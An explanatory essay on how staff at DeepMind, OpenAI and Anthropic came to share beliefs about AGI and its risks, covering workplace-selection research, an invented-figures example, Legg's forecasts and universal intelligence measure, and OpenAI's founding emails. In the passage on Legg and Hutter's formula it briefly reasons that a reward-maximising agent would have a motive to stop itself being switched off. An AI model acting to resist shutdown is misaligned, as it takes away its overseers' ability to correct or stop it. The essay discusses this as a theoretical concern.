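# The founding beliefs of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and how the labs came to be staffed by people who share them

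## How the staff of a company come to share a belief

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, which train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Many people who work at them expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, within years. Many also see AGI as an existential risk, a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Some of them may have held this view before they joined. If so, their agreement is evidence about who takes these jobs and only weak evidence about the machines. Outsiders often treat it as expert testimony, presuming that the people who build the systems are worried because of something they have seen. The view could still be correct even if someone reached it in 2005 by reasoning alone.

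Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Most of the public first heard of it through its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. A group from OpenAI, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its models are called Claude.

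Some of the labs' staff came from two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. It took shape around Oxford from about 2009, focused mainly on global poverty, and later came to rank AI among the greatest risks. The rationalist community centers on LessWrong, a forum the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and related groups. Its members wanted to learn to reason better, and were discussing the dangers of superintelligent AI in the 2000s, when no company had anything like it.

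### When a person forms the belief

Selection makes people who already hold a belief more common in a group without changing anyone's mind. It includes self-selection, in which people decide whether to apply, accept an offer or stay, and screening, in which the employer prefers candidates with certain beliefs or values, as when an interviewer asks what a candidate thinks of the company's mission. It also includes attrition, because a group's average belief changes when people who disagree leave at a different rate from those who agree. If selection explains the agreement at a lab, its believers held the belief before they joined, and a blog post, thesis or letter from that time ought to show it.

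Exposure is a change of belief caused by first-hand evidence from building or testing AI systems. A researcher who sees larger and larger networks gain abilities that nobody aimed for might come to accept the scaling hypothesis, and might also come to expect AGI sooner. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that larger networks trained with more data and computing power will keep gaining general abilities without a fundamentally new method. On this account, researchers change their minds after they are hired and soon after a particular result. The people closest to the experiment should do so first, and researchers elsewhere should follow once they can read about it.

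Socialisation also changes beliefs after hiring, but through colleagues and company culture rather than new evidence about AI. If this is happening, new staff should drift over months towards the opinions of the people they spend time with at work. A recruiter or an accountant who never sees an experiment should drift about as far as an engineer does.

According to the incentive explanation, staff hold or voice a belief because it serves their pay, status or employer. If so, the belief should appear when a person gets the job and weaken after they have left and sold their shares. This is the hardest explanation to test by dates, because a candidate who badly wants the job has a reason to profess the belief at the interview, and will then look the same on paper as someone who has held it for years.

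These processes combine in real careers. A student reads LessWrong, takes a job at a lab because of it, and grows more certain after a month with an unreleased model. This is self-selection followed by exposure, and a survey that records only "believes AGI is dangerous" would show neither.

### Attraction, selection, attrition

Benjamin Schneider, an American organisational psychologist, set out the standard account of selection at work in a 1987 article, "The People Make the Place". The article starts from an objection to laboratory experiments that he had taken up in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior* (1982). The objection is that people outside the laboratory mostly choose their situations, so psychologists who assign them to situations at random, and then conclude that situations govern behaviour, have removed the choice that researchers of workplaces need to study.

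The model runs in a cycle. A founder sets goals that reflect what kind of person the founder is. People who find the goals congenial apply, which Schneider calls attraction and which is self-selection at the application stage. The organisation then picks the applicants who seem to suit it. Schneider calls this selection, in a narrower sense than the one above, and it corresponds to screening. Some recruits find that they do not fit, and they leave sooner than the rest. Those who remain are more alike than the applicants were, and since they now do the recruiting, the next round starts from a narrower range of people. Schneider expected this to produce ingrown organisations that cannot adapt. More than thirty years later, Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, still held that an organisation depends on who is attracted, selected and retained. He also attributed the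 failure of the merger between Chrysler and Mercedes to the different kinds of people in the two companies, which probably gives personnel too much weight.

The cycle doesn't require anyone to change their mind, so it is a natural model for a lab whose staff agree about AGI. But the model depends on an organisation's staff becoming more alike over time, and the evidence for that is mixed.

The best-known support for the model is *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), which compared the personality scores of about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations across American industry and found a significant link between a manager's personality and the organisation that employed them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the statistical test only detects differences between group averages, and two firms can have different averages while each employs every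 sort of person. *Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations* (Bradley-Geist and Landis, 2012) pointed out that the generally favourable evidence for the model often rests on tests of this kind.

The model describes how people within an organisation become more alike over time, yet until recently researchers had tested it on data from a single date. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, used several waves of data to follow the process. They found that people within each organisation became more alike and that organisations became more different from one another, to a degree that varied with the personality trait. Employers' choices among applicants contributed most to the similarity within organisations, while applicants' choices of where to apply contributed most to the differences between them. Assuming that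 beliefs behave as personality does, a lab's hiring decisions would contribute most to the similarity among its staff, and its pool of applicants would contribute most to how they differ from the staff of other technology firms.

Other findings go against the model. *Testing the homogeneity hypothesis of personality* (2021) reports agreement in personality profiles of only 10–39% within organisations, against 30–63% within industry sectors and 56–68% within countries. *Do People Make the Place?* found only weak support for the attraction step. In its experiment, subjects received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. Of the needs that the researchers measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organisation and those who chose the other. For the attrition step, *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition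 Hypothesis* re-examined data from 1983 on managerial, professional and technical employees, and found no relationship between personality similarity and leaving.

Occupation is also a confounding factor for AI companies. Jackson and Chung (2008) stress in *The People Make the Place Complicated* that personality and values go along with choice of occupation, so an apparent effect of personality may really be an effect of occupation. A lab full of machine-learning researchers will share whatever opinions machine-learning researchers hold everywhere. The fair comparison is with researchers at universities and other companies, because a gap between lab staff and the general public proves little about the lab.

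Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, came closest to separating the mechanisms. They used a German panel survey that followed the same workers from 2005 to 2017, and divided the workers into joiners, stayers and leavers. Joiners with similar personalities went into similar occupations. People were more likely to leave an occupation if their personalities differed more from those of others in it. Stayers in similar occupations grew more alike over time. The researchers call this socialisation, but they define the term as any change that work causes in a person, so it includes exposure as well.

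All three effects appeared in every period studied, and all three were small. Between 2005 and 2009, for example, pairs of people who both stayed in an occupation had started out an average of 22.85 points apart on the personality measure, compared with 22.90 points for pairs in which one stayed and one left. With thousands of workers and about a million pairs to compare, a difference of 0.05 is statistically reliable, but it would be too small to notice in any one office.

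None of these researchers studied beliefs about technology, which probably behave differently from personality traits. A job advertisement seldom reveals how extraverted the staff are, but it can state that the company is trying to build AGI safely, so applicants can sort themselves by belief far more sharply than by temperament. Adults also revise their opinions more readily than their personalities, so colleagues and evidence have more opportunity to change what they believe. The small effects in the personality literature are therefore a poor guide to how strong either process is at a lab. The literature is more useful as a lesson in method, which is that researchers should follow people from before they join a company until after they leave.

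### What founders leave behind

Schneider's cycle begins with a founder. The classic account of how long a founder's influence lasts is a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, "Social Structure and Organizations". He argued that organisations keep features of the period in which they were founded, because founders build with the labour, technology and ideas of their day. The resulting structure persists because it still works, because people inside have a stake in it, or because no competitor forces a change. Stinchcombe was thinking mostly of whole industries and eras. Later researchers applied the idea to single companies, where founder imprinting means the lasting effect of founders' early choices on later hiring and culture.

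The most detailed test took place in Silicon Valley, where James Baron and Michael Hannan of Stanford ran the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, identified 676 technology firms that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. They approached 250, and 100 agreed to take part. Interviewers asked each founder whether they had started with an organisational "model or blueprint" in mind, and about two-thirds could describe one.

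Some founders expected people to stay out of affection for the company, while others expected interesting work or money to keep them. To keep the work on track, founders looked to peer pressure, professional standards or formal management. When hiring, some wanted skills for the task at hand, some wanted long-term potential, and others wanted values and cultural fit. The researchers called the combination of affection, peer pressure and hiring for fit the "commitment model". Its opposite was the "factory model", in which people work for money, under managers, at tasks that the employer has specified in advance.

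Founders who wanted to hire for fit went on to build that aim into personnel policy, by screening applicants and socialising new staff. Firms that started with the commitment model introduced background checks on prospective employees at about six times the rate of factory-model firms, after controlling for industry, size and age, although only 32 firms in the analysis had introduced such checks. Commitment-model firms were also quicker to set up orientation programmes.

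Founders may misremember, and describe whatever the company later became as their original plan. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) partly answers this concern, drawing on *Building the iron cage* (Baron and colleagues, 1999). The model the founder recalled, but not the current chief executive's model, predicted how much management and administration a company had when the researchers visited. If founders had been fitting their stories to the present, the chief executive's model should have been the better predictor.

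The founder's imprint often does not last. In the later, larger sample of 156 companies, 86 founders had described a model that clearly fit one of the five types the researchers were by then using. In 46 of those 86 companies, the chief executive at the time of the visit described the same type. Growth is one source of pressure to change. Hannan told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company grows, but that moving to them from a commitment model is dangerous.

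The project's most striking finding is how dangerous it is to change the founder's model. Doing so roughly tripled the hazard of failure, meaning the rate at which surviving companies failed, whereas bringing in an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference to it. That estimate rests on only 28 failures, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) traced one way the damage happens. In more than 100 of the companies, changing the model raised staff turnover, and the extra departures came mainly from the most senior employees. They call this "old guard disenchantment", meaning that people left because the company was no longer the kind they had joined.

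Baron and Hannan's interviewers asked founders how they meant to employ people, not what they believed about their technology. Applying the finding to AI labs therefore assumes that a founder who expects AGI and hires for shared values will tend to hire people who expect it too, and that this habit will outlast the company's early years. The sample is also biased towards companies that survived, because a start-up had to reach ten employees before its founder could be interviewed.

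### An example with invented figures

Small preferences at each stage can add up to a large majority or a large minority, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 10,000 people could do the work at some lab and that 200 of them already believe that AGI is near and dangerous. Of these believers, 50% apply, compared with 5% of the others. The lab accepts 20% of the believers who apply and 10% of the other applicants. Each year 10% of the believers on the staff and 30% of the others leave, and the lab hires nobody else.

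| Stage (invented figures) | Believers | Others | Believers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent pool | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Applicants | 100 | 490 | 17% |
| Hires | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Still employed after one year | 18 | 34 | 34% |
| Still employed after two years | 16 | 24 | 40% |

Belief has gone from one person in fifty to two in five, and nobody has changed their mind. The calculation is easier to follow in odds, the ratio of believers to others. The odds start at 2 to 98, and each stage multiplies them by the ratio of the two groups' rates:

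(2 ÷ 98) × 10 × 2 × (0.9 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 0.67

Odds of 0.67 to 1 mean that believers make up about 40% of the staff. Because the factors multiply, only the ratios between the two groups' rates matter, so application rates of 5% and 0.5% would give the same result. If the lab did not screen for belief and accepted both groups at the same rate, the factor of 2 would drop out, but believers would still make up about 25% of the staff after two years, only because of people's decisions to apply and to leave.

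Suppose a second lab draws on the same pool with no selection of any kind. Believers are 2% of its hires, and believers and non-believers leave at the same rate. Over two years, about 39% of the non-believers come to share the belief, whether because of what they see in their experiments or what they hear at lunch. The believers' share is then 2% plus 39% of 98%, which is again about 40%.

A survey on that day would give the same number at both labs, even though nobody at one has changed their mind and 38 of every 100 employees at the other have. Rossetti and colleagues make the same point about personality: it is difficult to tell from a snapshot of the people in an occupation which process made them alike.

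Questioning recruits on arrival would have shown a clear difference between the labs, since believers made up 29% of the first lab's intake and 2% of the second's. Exit interviews would also help, since about 87% of those who left the first lab were non-believers. Asking current staff when they came to their view is less reliable, because their memories are open to the same doubts as the Silicon Valley founders' recollections. What a person wrote before taking the job is better evidence, and for DeepMind's founders such writing goes back to the 2000s.

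## DeepMind, 2000 to 2014: expecting AGI before deep learning worked

Shane Legg first forecast AGI about ten years before DeepMind was founded. He told TIME in 2023 that he made the forecast while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In that book, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from the growth of computing power that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades. Legg's estimate was 2025. His forecast was not based on what computers could already do, since none at the time could hold a real conversation or reliably name the objects in a photograph.

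The forecast changed Legg's career. In 2002 he came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence", independently of the physicist Mark Gubrud, who had used it in 1997. In 2003 he began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of ideal learning machines. Most of his thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mathematics about agents with unlimited computing power. At the end, he discusses what superintelligent machines would mean for the world and whether the question deserves more study.

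*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) records that the thesis won a $10,000 prize in the name of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute was Yudkowsky's non-profit, which argued that superhuman AI would be dangerous unless its makers first worked out how to make it friendly. So by 2008 Legg was in good standing with the people who worried most about AI. He had held his date for AGI for nine years by then, so they can't have given it to him, but they may well have shaped his view of the danger.

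*The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* (2025) quotes Legg predicting in 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind to build AGI, that through greed, wishful thinking and ignorance, "in general safety will come second to progress".

### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and made each part precise. An agent and its environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is then:

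Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent, defined as the rule it uses to choose its next action from everything that has happened so far. Each μ is one environment, such as a game of chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so it is 1/1,024 for an environment that takes 10 bits to describe and about a millionth for one that takes 20. Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

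Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure because it gets a high reward in one fairly complicated environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest score. It weighs every possible environment against its experience and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

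No one can build AIXI or calculate an exact score, because K is not computable. Legg and Veness tried to turn the formula into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which lists Legg's affiliation as DeepMind. The weights are also open to dispute. They rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that foundation, though it welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments. K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds only a small constant to a program's length, but a constant of ten bits could still change an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

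Humans have no special place on this scale, so an agent far more intelligent than humans is as well defined as one far less intelligent. The framework also gives a theoretical reason for worry. An agent that maximises its total reward loses reward if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whether or not its designers intended it to. But the formula doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, so Legg relied on other evidence for the timing.

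### The forecasts

Legg reviewed his prediction on his blog at the end of each year. He gave his evidence most fully in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (December 2009). He plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and expected them to reach about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. (A machine first passed that mark on the same benchmark in 2022.) He concluded that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the open question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

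His evidence about algorithms came from neuroscience. He had spent the year among neuroscientists, who told him that the brain learns by trial and error from rewards, using a form of reinforcement learning close to methods computer scientists already had. He argued that each such finding narrowed the search for a design that works. He admitted that the cortex was "the really tough nut to crack" and that neuroscientists would probably be little help with it for at least five years. He guessed that deep belief networks (an early kind of deep learning) and a handful of related methods would be able to do what the cortex does within ten years.

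The argument is respectable but depends on a large guess. He had data on the growth in computing power and good authority for his claims about reinforcement learning, but only a hunch about the cortex. Even so, he guessed the right family of methods about three years before most of the field took it up.

In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman asked why Legg should be so confident if other people with comparable knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He added that there was "quite likely a selection bias here", in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all these areas. When Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as an expert who disagreed very strongly, Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's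 right."

His forecasts changed little over the years:

| Date | Central forecast | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| About 1999 to 2009 | 2025 | None |
| December 2009 | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028 | 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011, answers for LessWrong | 50% by 2028 | 10% by 2018, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011 | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028 | None |
| 2023, to TIME | 50% by 2028 | None |

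The December 2011 figures describe a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates. Its midpoint is about 2027, close to the 50% date he had given LessWrong. The late dates are less consistent, because in 2009 he put at least 90% of the probability before the end of 2036, but in 2011 he did not reach 90% until 2050.

In 2023 TIME reported that Shane Legg had made the 2028 prediction more than two decades earlier and had not changed his mind. This is slightly simplified, since by his own account his estimate was 2025 until he first wrote down a full distribution in 2009. Still, the estimate moved by only three years, so it is hard to attribute to anything he saw at DeepMind.

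Legg also answered a question from LessWrong about how likely human extinction would be as a result of badly done AI. People often quote his answer without its conditions. He thought extinction would probably come eventually, and that what mattered was whether it came within about a year of human-level AI or within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within about a year at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He was firmer about how the risks ranked, calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

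Another of Legg's answers explains how someone with this view could start an AGI company. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before building it, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its safety to be "very shaky". His point is fair, but it also served his interests, since he had co-founded an AGI company the year before. He also wrote that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

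### Hassabis and Suleyman

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said in an interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2026) that the two met at a lecture on AI safety. Legg wrote in his December 2009 post that he had recently given a talk at the Gatsby Unit on the singularity, the idea that progress would accelerate rapidly once machines surpassed people. This may have been the same lecture, but neither account confirms it.

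Hassabis came to AI through games. He was a chess master at thirteen and lead programmer of the video game *Theme Park* at seventeen, and later founded a game studio, Elixir, which closed in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience and showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, who were already known to have memory loss, also struggle to imagine new experiences. He wanted AGI mainly as a tool for science. Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes him as baffled that a table made of mostly empty atoms feels solid, and says he expects a machine to help explain it.

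The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But Hassabis shared that crowd's assumption that AGI would be safest if a single group built it. He pictured an elite team in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project.

The evidence for what Hassabis believed in 2009 is weaker than the evidence for Legg, who left dated posts. The main source for Hassabis is Mallaby's book, which draws on more than thirty hours of conversation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Those conversations took place more than a decade after the events, and the doubts about the Silicon Valley founders' memories apply to him too. His choice of games, computer science and neuroscience shows a long interest in building intelligent machines, but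 not when he began to think them dangerous.

Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of the Hassabis family, had left Oxford at nineteen to help found a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and had worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. Hassabis reportedly pitched DeepMind to him over a game of poker. Suleyman wanted technology that would help people soon. According to the Millicosm blog's *Book Review* of Mallaby, Legg talked about radical life extension and Hassabis dreamed of predicting how proteins fold, while Suleyman talked to nurses and found that they needed better pagers. The reviewer thinks Suleyman never believed in superintelligence the way Legg did. If that is right, the founders did not fear AGI equally when they started DeepMind. Legg had put the fear in writing, Hassabis probably shared much of it, and Suleyman's early concerns were mostly about other things.

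### Paying for a company with no product

Hassabis later recalled that "finding initial funding for this was very hard," as quoted in Tremendous (2026), an angel investor's blog. The investor thinks most of those who declined to invest had good reasons, starting with the lack of a product or revenue.

The founders met their first backer, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, through Legg's contacts. In the Millicosm *Book Review*'s retelling of Mallaby, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house, planning to talk about chess. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which retells the story from the New York Times, he spoke about the bishop and the knight,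 which have the same nominal value but very different strengths.

Thiel's reasons seem to have been more about investing than danger. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a clearly contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he had decided not to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre complaint for 2012, but it makes more sense if Thiel wanted to invest in an unpopular idea while it was cheap.

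Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was closer to Legg's view. In a May 2011 conversation with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring AI safety to his attention (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). People often name him and Thiel as DeepMind's funders. When a writer on LessWrong did so, Tallinn called this "moderately misleading". He said that he had taken no part in the first round, and that his investment fund had joined only the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company.

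So Tallinn's worry about AI can't explain DeepMind's first funding. The introduction came through the Singularity Institute's circle, one of the few places in 2010 where an investor might take a plan for AGI seriously.

### The first recruits

Legg told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the state of the art.

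This tested candidates' composure more than their agreement, so someone who thought AGI was a century off but enjoyed the argument would presumably have passed. It should still have raised the share of believers, partly through Legg's own judgement and partly because candidates who found the talk absurd could go elsewhere. The size of the effect is unknown, because there is no record of how many people it put off or how many Legg turned down.

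Its best-documented effect is on Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's first chief operating officer in 2018. She recounts in a video for CNN (2024) that she first had about 50 hours of interviews, in which she weighed the risks and benefits of AI. She told TIME that conversations with Legg had led her to worry about her children's future. In 2023 she signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and by 2026 she was Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, according to Fortune (2026). Because she attributes at least part of her worry to conversations with a colleague, her case is closer to socialisation than to selection or exposure.

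Others joined for the science, or because of Hassabis. David Silver, who later led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, had been Hassabis's friend at Cambridge and a programmer at Elixir. He left the studio worn out, read a textbook on reinforcement learning and went to Canada to study under one of its authors. He came to DeepMind through games and mathematics, and his path there can be explained without any belief about the end of the world. His background in games was not unusual. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), writing for Google DeepMind, say that many of their colleagues are former game developers.

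Nobody seems to have counted how many of the early researchers shared Legg's view. The nearest figure is from 2023, when an internal AGI community that Legg had started had around 600 members, about a quarter of the staff. It's a poor substitute, because Google Brain had joined the company that April, a person can be keen on AGI without fearing it, and many people with firm views don't join discussion groups. But it hardly suggests that everyone at the company accepted the founders' forecast.

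Publications from the period don't help much either. In 2009 Legg wrote that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading figures in deep learning, thought his forecast was crazy and did not change their minds until 2023. A student from a lab like theirs who joined DeepMind in 2011 might have agreed with Legg and kept quiet, or just wanted a well-paid job doing interesting research.

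### Atari and the sale to Google

In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network from Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, convinced much of the field that deep learning worked. DeepMind was already two years old. Its first public success came in December 2013, with a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

The program is a small working example of the set-up in Legg and Hutter's formula. The observation is the picture on the screen, the actions are the joystick moves and the reward is the change in the score. A neural network looks at the last few frames and estimates how many points will follow each possible move. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate and occasionally makes a random one. It then compares its estimate with the points it received plus its new estimate for what comes next, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference,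 so the estimates improve over many games. Discover's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games* describes the result in *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. After 600 rounds, the program had learned to dig a tunnel round the side and let the ball destroy the wall from behind.

In 2011 LessWrong asked Legg what milestone would mean that human-level AI was within five years. He answered that "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and transfer its understanding from one to another. The Atari program met part of the first condition in 2013, when it learned seven games and outplayed a human expert at three. It transferred nothing between games, because each one needed a newly trained network. Still, this was the first strong evidence from DeepMind's own experiments that one method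 could learn many tasks. Anyone there who changed their mind because of it did so more than three years after the company began.

By then the company was short of money. Competition for deep-learning researchers had pushed up salaries, Thiel had stopped investing, and Hassabis was spending about half his time in California asking for funds, which he hated. In January 2014 he sold DeepMind to Google. Reports of the price range from $400 million to $650 million. He turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (Fortune, 2026). He also turned down a bid from Elon Musk, already a small shareholder, who reacted by helping to start a rival.

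According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The founders also required Google not to use their technology for weapons and to set up an independent committee, which press reports called an ethics board, to oversee AGI.

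These conditions are the best evidence from the time that the founders' concern about AGI went beyond Legg's blog. They are not conclusive, because a founder who only wanted to keep control of his laboratory might have asked for the same committee. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis doubted not only whether Google could be trusted with the technology but also whether so large a company could make good decisions. The committee held a tense meeting at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and no longer exists, according to the Millicosm *Book Review*. Google has also dropped the pledge on weapons, and by 2025 it was selling services that include DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, as TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) reported.

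## OpenAI, 2014 to 2018: founded on fear of who would build AGI first

Elon Musk failed to buy DeepMind in January 2014, and less than two years later he and Sam Altman announced a rival to it. Much of what they wrote to each other in between became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman had turned a charity into a business. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, compiled by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, combines emails from the court file with others that OpenAI had released in its defence. The emails are better evidence of belief than Hassabis's interviews because they were written at the time and not for the public. But lawyers for the two opposing sides chose most of them, and emails that helped neither side may never be released.

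### Altman's posts on machine intelligence

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe them out in pursuit of almost any goal, and that the first such machine might gain a lead no rival could close. If so, it matters a great deal who builds the first one. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He then gave $10 million for research on AI risk to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. This was a lot for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of Bostrom's institute at Oxford and of Yudkowsky's, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at about $1 million each.

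Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and advises start-ups. In early 2015 he wrote two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and praised Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. Much like Bostrom, he argued that a machine wouldn't have to hate people to kill them, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using.

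Altman was much less sure about timing. He found it hard to say with any confidence whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred, and in the second post he guessed "decades". He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that neural networks and reinforcement learning had done better than he expected, for example at captioning photographs and at beating people at video games from the screen alone. The second example is almost certainly DeepMind's Atari program. So other people's AI results had impressed Altman before he had a lab.

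In the second post, Altman called for regulation. He wanted governments to monitor companies' progress, require safeguards such as computers cut off from any network, and fund safety research. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March. At the end, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. The others included Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So Altman was taking advice from effective altruists and rationalists before OpenAI existed. They may have given him the fear or only helped him express it.

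### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk has said that OpenAI exists because of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. In a television interview quoted in the comments on the email archives, he recalled talking to Page late into the night and concluding that Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. The New York Times described a quarrel between them at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page said that people would merge with machines, and that different kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk replied that if so, humanity was doomed. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and Musk later called the insult "the last straw".

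The accounts disagree about when the quarrel happened. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013, which would help explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. If the New York Times is right, the quarrel came after Musk had agreed to Altman's plan for a laboratory, so it can't have been the origin of OpenAI. None of the published emails from 2015 mentions it. One commenter on LessWrong suspects that Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors if Page had been more cautious, because people like Musk tend to think they should do the most important job themselves. This seems plausible, since by early 2016 the person Musk feared most was apparently Hassabis.

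### The plan of May and June 2015

On 25 May 2015, less than three months after calling for regulation, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", the model Hassabis also had in mind for DeepMind. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would get start-up-like pay if it worked.

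Even if nobody can stop AI, a second well-funded laboratory may make it arrive sooner and leave both laboratories less time for safety. Altman doesn't consider this risk in his email. Anyone who trusts himself more than whoever is currently ahead could also make his argument.

Musk thought it was "probably worth a conversation". On 24 June Altman sent him a fuller plan, which The Verge (2026) lists as Exhibit 5 at the trial. The mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", which Altman called the version of the future that "seems the safest". He added that "safety should be a first-class requirement". The laboratory would start with seven to ten people. Researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, so they would have less reason to cut corners. Five others would govern the laboratory and decide how to use the technology for the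 good of the world: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was already the main donor behind Karnofsky's grant-making.

Altman also had a letter on regulation and suggested holding it back until the laboratory was running. He expected more people to support the letter then. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

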